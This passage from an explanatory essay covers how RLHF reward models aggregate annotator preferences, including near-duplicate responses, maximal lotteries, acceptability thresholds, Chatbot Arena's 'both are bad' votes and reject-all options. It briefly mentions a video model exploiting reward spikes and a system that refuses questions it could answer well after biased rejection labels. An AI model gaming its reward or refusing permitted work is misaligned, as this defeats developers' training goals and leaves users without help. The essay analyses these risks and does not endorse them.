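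The weights also depend on where the boundary of the space is set. Procaccia and colleagues used a high-dimensional cube in their main test and acknowledge that it may contain many points that don't correspond to reasonable answers. Their results were similar when they used only the region near the observed responses. In either case, a garbled response could receive a large weight just because it is far from all the others.

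Other weighting rules are possible. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) sets out conditions that such rules should meet, including that similar items share their weight and that moving an item slightly changes the weights only slightly. These conditions can rule out bad rules, but developers still have to decide which differences between responses count as small.

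### Two meanings of independence

People discussing these failures often use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for two different properties. In Luce's sense, which concerns how people choose, the ratio between two options' choice probabilities stays fixed whatever other options are available. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that researchers often criticise this assumption as too restrictive but still use it because it keeps the mathematics manageable.

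In voting theory, independence of irrelevant alternatives means that a group's choice between two options must depend only on how each member ranks those two. A reward model can satisfy Luce's condition while the training process as a whole violates the voting condition.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding a third option can reverse how a reward model ranks the other two. In its example, five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue third, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. If the data compare only red and blue, blue wins 60% of the time and gets the higher reward. If the data also include green, blue still beats red 60% of the time, but red's fitted reward is 0.31 points higher than blue's.

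Luce's condition holds within each fitted model. For example, the model trained with green predicts that people choose red over blue at odds of 58 to 42, whether or not green is available. The voting condition fails because adding green to the training data reversed the fitted order of red and blue, although nobody changed how they rank those two.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced the reversal with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They generated 2,048 comparisons from this population and trained the model to name its favourite colour. Standard RLHF produced a model that almost always answered blue when the data contained two colours and red when it contained three. A model trained with a self-play method that approximates a maximal lottery almost always answered blue in both cases.

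Another simulation used three people whose rankings form a cycle, so that each colour beats one of the others and loses to the other. Standard RLHF settled on green, an arbitrary choice among equals, whereas self-play gave each colour about a third of the time. The voters in these simulations never made mistakes and each answer was a single word, so the results confirm the theory in simple conditions but don't show how large the effect is in a chatbot.

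A defender of the Borda rule could reply that green is relevant after all. The two people who prefer red rank blue two places below it, while the three who prefer blue rank red only one place below. The extra place might suggest that red's supporters have the stronger preference, in which case red could be the better choice for the group.

The number of places between two responses in a ranking is a poor guide to preference strength when some responses are near-duplicates, though it can be reasonable when the options are spread out fairly evenly. Everybody ranks green directly below red, so green could simply be a slightly worse version of red. In voting theory, red and green count as clones because nobody ranks anything else between them. Adding a slightly worse copy of red puts another place between red and blue for red's supporters without making them care any more about the difference.

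Exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-duplicate can. If people prefer a paraphrase to the original winner 50.1% of the time, and the paraphrase also beats every other response, the lottery moves all its probability to the paraphrase. That would make little difference to users, since both versions give the same answer.

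## Whether any of the options is acceptable

Even if a reward model handles near-duplicates correctly, it may give its highest score to a response that people would refuse. A person's acceptability threshold is the quality below which they would rather have none of the options.

An annotator might judge two pairs of responses. The first pair contains a good explanation of photosynthesis and an excellent one. In the second, which answers a question about treating a burn, one response recommends butter and the other recommends bleach. The annotator picks the excellent explanation and the butter. Each judgment is recorded as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, which doesn't show whether the annotator would have accepted the chosen response.

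Fallback choices don't reveal the threshold either. Eli, from the earlier example, gives responses A, B and C utilities of 10, 1 and 0, so B is Eli's fallback choice. But if receiving no response has a utility of 3 for Eli, Eli would refuse B. Even a full ranking of a hundred responses doesn't show which ones a person would refuse.

### Answering, asking or declining

Reward scores learned from comparisons can't be used to set a threshold for acceptability, because adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change the comparisons. This becomes a problem when a system can do something other than answer.

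Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight. Declining to answer has a utility of 0, giving the right dose 10, and giving a wrong dose −50. Asking for the weight leads to the right dose, but the delay reduces the utility by 1, to 9.

| Chance that the chatbot's dose is right | Answering | Asking | Declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −2 | 9 | 0 |
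| 90% | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| 99% | 9.4 | 9 | 0 |

The chatbot should answer immediately only in the last row. If the parent can't find out the weight, the chatbot should decline at 80% and answer at 90%. Comparing two draft doses could show which is better, but not whether the better one is preferable to asking for the weight or declining to answer.

### What a forced choice hides

An annotator who must pick a winner may be indifferent between two good answers, may reject both, or may be unable to judge them.

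| Annotator's view | Forced choice | With "tie" and "both bad" buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Both good, neither better | A or B at random | Tie |
| Both unacceptable, A less bad | A | Both bad |
| Unable to judge | A or B at random | A guess, or either button |

The extra buttons separate the first two cases, but an annotator who votes "both bad" can no longer indicate that A was less bad. An annotator who can't follow the answers also has no button they can honestly choose.

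*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* cites survey research in which people without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Their answers change dramatically when the survey adds an "I don't know" option. In PRISM, one participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a participant gave clearly different ratings to identical content, and attributed 25 of them to the participant having no real preference. They chose these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the figure doesn't show how common such answers are overall.

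In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an AI assistant should use what it remembers about a user's preferences, annotators selected every reply they considered acceptable. They could also mark themselves as uncertain, which counted as a different answer from selecting none.

### What abstentions and repeated questions reveal

Saravanan and colleagues, who showed that a 50–50 split can hide three different populations, also work out exactly what each kind of feedback reveals. They assume that annotators with no preference pick at random when they have to choose. The table shows four populations in which A wins 70% of forced choices:

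| Population | Same annotator gives different answers when asked twice | Abstains if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always pick A, 60% have no preference | 30% | 60% |
| 40% always pick A, 60% waver evenly between A and B | 30% | 0% |

Anonymous forced choices show only the average direction of preference, which here is a 40-point lead for A. That lead is consistent with anywhere from 0% to 60% of the annotators having no preference.

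A developer can use repeated questions to tell the first two populations from each other and from the last two. Telling the third from the fourth requires an option to abstain, so the developer needs both kinds of feedback to distinguish all four.

Forced choices reveal even less if annotators without a preference don't pick at random. Suppose 40% of annotators have no preference and always click the answer on the left, while the rest split evenly. The left answer then gets 70% of the choices, although only 30% of annotators prefer it and another 30% prefer the other answer.

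A single abstain button shows only the total share of annotators who don't choose. Saravanan and colleagues prove that it can't distinguish ties from pairs that annotators find impossible to compare. For the same reason, it can't distinguish two good answers from two bad ones.

One paper suggests collecting more feedback when many people abstain, personalising the model when disagreement persists, and otherwise treating disagreement as noise. It tests this rule only on synthetic data that matches its assumptions. Each simulated question had 512 forced choices, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with abstention allowed. Real datasets rarely have more than five judgments per pair, and real annotators may abstain to save effort.

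### How often people reject both answers

Visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote for either answer, call a tie or say that both answers are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.8 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Visitors chose "both are bad" in 17.0% of the votes and a tie in another 18.7%, so they picked no winner in more than a third.

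*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that developers typically discard ties or give them a neutral label. Ties do contain some information about preference strength. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, but 21.1% for closely matched pairs. Liu and colleagues, who code a tie as 0.5, found that adding some tied pairs improved reward models. But this label only pulls the two answers' scores together, so it has the same effect whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible.

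Chen and colleagues assume that a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls below the voter's threshold. That threshold seems to have risen. Among votes on the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes grew by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Among votes that named a winner, however, the stronger model's share stayed the same during 2024.

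Individual voters also became harsher, so new visitors don't fully explain the change. Harder questions could explain some of it, but the share still grew by 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. The data can't show whether voters raised their standards or noticed more flaws. In either case, an answer that voters accepted in 2023 was more likely to be rejected in 2024, so developers who pool labels from both years mix two standards.

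Developers can correct for this by having people keep judging a fixed set of reference pairs. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the trend on other unchanged pairs, the average rise for a model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction helps developers track whether a model has changed, but the newer, stricter standard may be the better target for training if users' needs have really grown.

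### A "none of these" option

Economists who study consumer choice often include an option to buy nothing. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, apply the idea to reward models by letting annotators reject every response. Rejection gets a fixed score of 0, and Luce's rule becomes

$$P(\text{choose } y_i) = \frac{e^{R(y_i)}}{1 + \sum_j e^{R(y_j)}}, \qquad P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{R(y_j)}}$$

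The option separates the two pairs from the start of this section. Suppose the reward gap is 1 in both:

| Pair | Scores | Choose the better | Choose the worse | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and good explanations | 4 and 3 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| Butter and bleach | −3 and −4 | 5% | 2% | 94% |

Among people who pick a response, the better one wins 73% of the time in both pairs, as in an ordinary comparison. But a positive score now means that, given a choice between the response and nothing, people would pick the response more than half the time. The zero point still depends on the prompt, since people may demand more of a factual answer than of a poem.

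Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing the data if rejections are very common or very rare. Discarding half of the rejections, for example, would raise every score by $\log 2$, or 0.69, and could push unacceptable responses above zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia, in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, gave annotators the option "Neither response is valid", then removed every pair for which even one annotator chose it. This may clean the data, but it also removes evidence that could have been used to set a zero point.

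Near-duplicates distort the scores here too. If 73% of people reject an answer shown alone, its score is −1. If annotators see ten paraphrases of it and 73% still reject them all, each paraphrase gets a fitted score of −3.3. Rho and Lee concede that sets of similar responses would need a richer model.

Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews. A language model with 270 million parameters wrote continuations, and a sentiment classifier stood in for people by accepting only positive ones. The reward model learned from 10,000 simulated choices, each between two continuations and the option to reject both. They then used best-of-N sampling and counted false acceptances, in which the winning continuation scored above zero but the classifier rejected it. Average quality improved with more continuations, but false acceptances rose from 104 with one continuation to 210 with 32, because each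 extra continuation is another chance for the reward model to overrate a bad one.

The proposed remedy is to raise the threshold as the number of drafts grows. If 95% of drafts on hard prompts score below zero, the best of 16 drafts must reach a score that only 0.3% of drafts exceed. With 32 drafts in two batches, this cut false acceptances to 63. If no draft passes, the system can decline or hand the question to a person.

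The stricter threshold also rejects good answers. Based on the paper's precision figures, it cut the number of acceptable continuations that passed from about 1,540 to about 1,040. Both numbers exceed the 1,000 test prompts the paper mentions, so the test set was probably larger. The simulated people followed Luce's rule exactly and never changed their standards, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with real annotators.

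### Approval labels and reference responses

Annotators can also approve or reject each response separately. If a response with score $R$ has a $\sigma(R)$ chance of approval, a score of 0 means that half of people approve of it, with no need to compare it to a second response. KTO, a training method from 2024, learns directly from single responses labeled desirable or undesirable.

Approval labels don't distinguish a good answer from an excellent one, so they work best alongside comparisons. They must also come from people actually judging whether a response is acceptable. Rho and Lee observe that researchers often treat the chosen response in a comparison as desirable. Advice to put butter on a burn would then become an example to imitate if it had been chosen over a worse response.

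An "unacceptable" label is more useful with a reason attached. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) collected judgments on contested questions together with the values behind them. On whether people should stop eating beef, one participant called two answers unacceptable because they imposed an opinion.

*SoliReward* (2025) uses pass-or-fail labels to train reward models for AI-generated video. It treats any two passing videos as tied and ranks every passing video above every failing one. It argues that without ties, training keeps widening the reward gaps between videos. This can create spikes in the reward, which a video model then learns to exploit. Approval labels may therefore help by limiting reward gaps as well as by marking what is acceptable.

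Developers who want to keep ordinary comparisons can include a fixed reference response, such as a polite refusal, among the options for every prompt and treat its score as zero. If people prefer the refusal to both butter and bleach, the system should decline. The refusal may win nearly 100% of comparisons, which makes the size of the gap unreliable, but the decision depends only on which response scores higher. A clarifying question can serve as a second reference on prompts that lack information. The result depends on how the reference is written, because a rude refusal would make poor answers look acceptable.

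### When annotators avoid hard judgments

Any option that lets annotators avoid choosing between answers also lets them skip difficult work. If an annotator who doesn't understand chemistry clicks "both bad" on correct chemistry answers, the reward model learns that those answers are unacceptable, and a system that relies on its scores will refuse questions it could have answered well.

Nvidia's guidelines reserve "Neither response is valid" for egregious cases, and annotators had to justify every choice in a sentence or two. These rules discourage overuse of the option, but they also change what it measures, because an annotator may prefer no answer to a mediocre one without considering the mediocre answer egregious.

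On Chatbot Arena, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than less experienced voters in the same month. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign of higher standards, but it could also reflect a habit of rejecting both answers to skip difficult comparisons.

Developers can check how annotators use options such as "no preference" or "both bad" by including pairs for which the correct response is known. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) found in simulations that a "no preference" button makes estimates more precise but can bias them. Removing the bias requires a model of when people press the button, and building that model requires their responses to pairs of identical items. Developers could similarly identify annotators who overuse "both bad" by showing them pairs of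 answers that experts have already approved.

Chen and colleagues recommend asking annotators, on every comparison, to choose the better answer and to judge separately whether each is acceptable. Annotators then can't save effort by rejecting both answers, because they still have to choose one. The record also shows which answer is better even when neither is acceptable, as with butter and bleach. Annotators who can't judge a pair still need a way to say so, and developers can send those pairs to someone with the relevant expertise.
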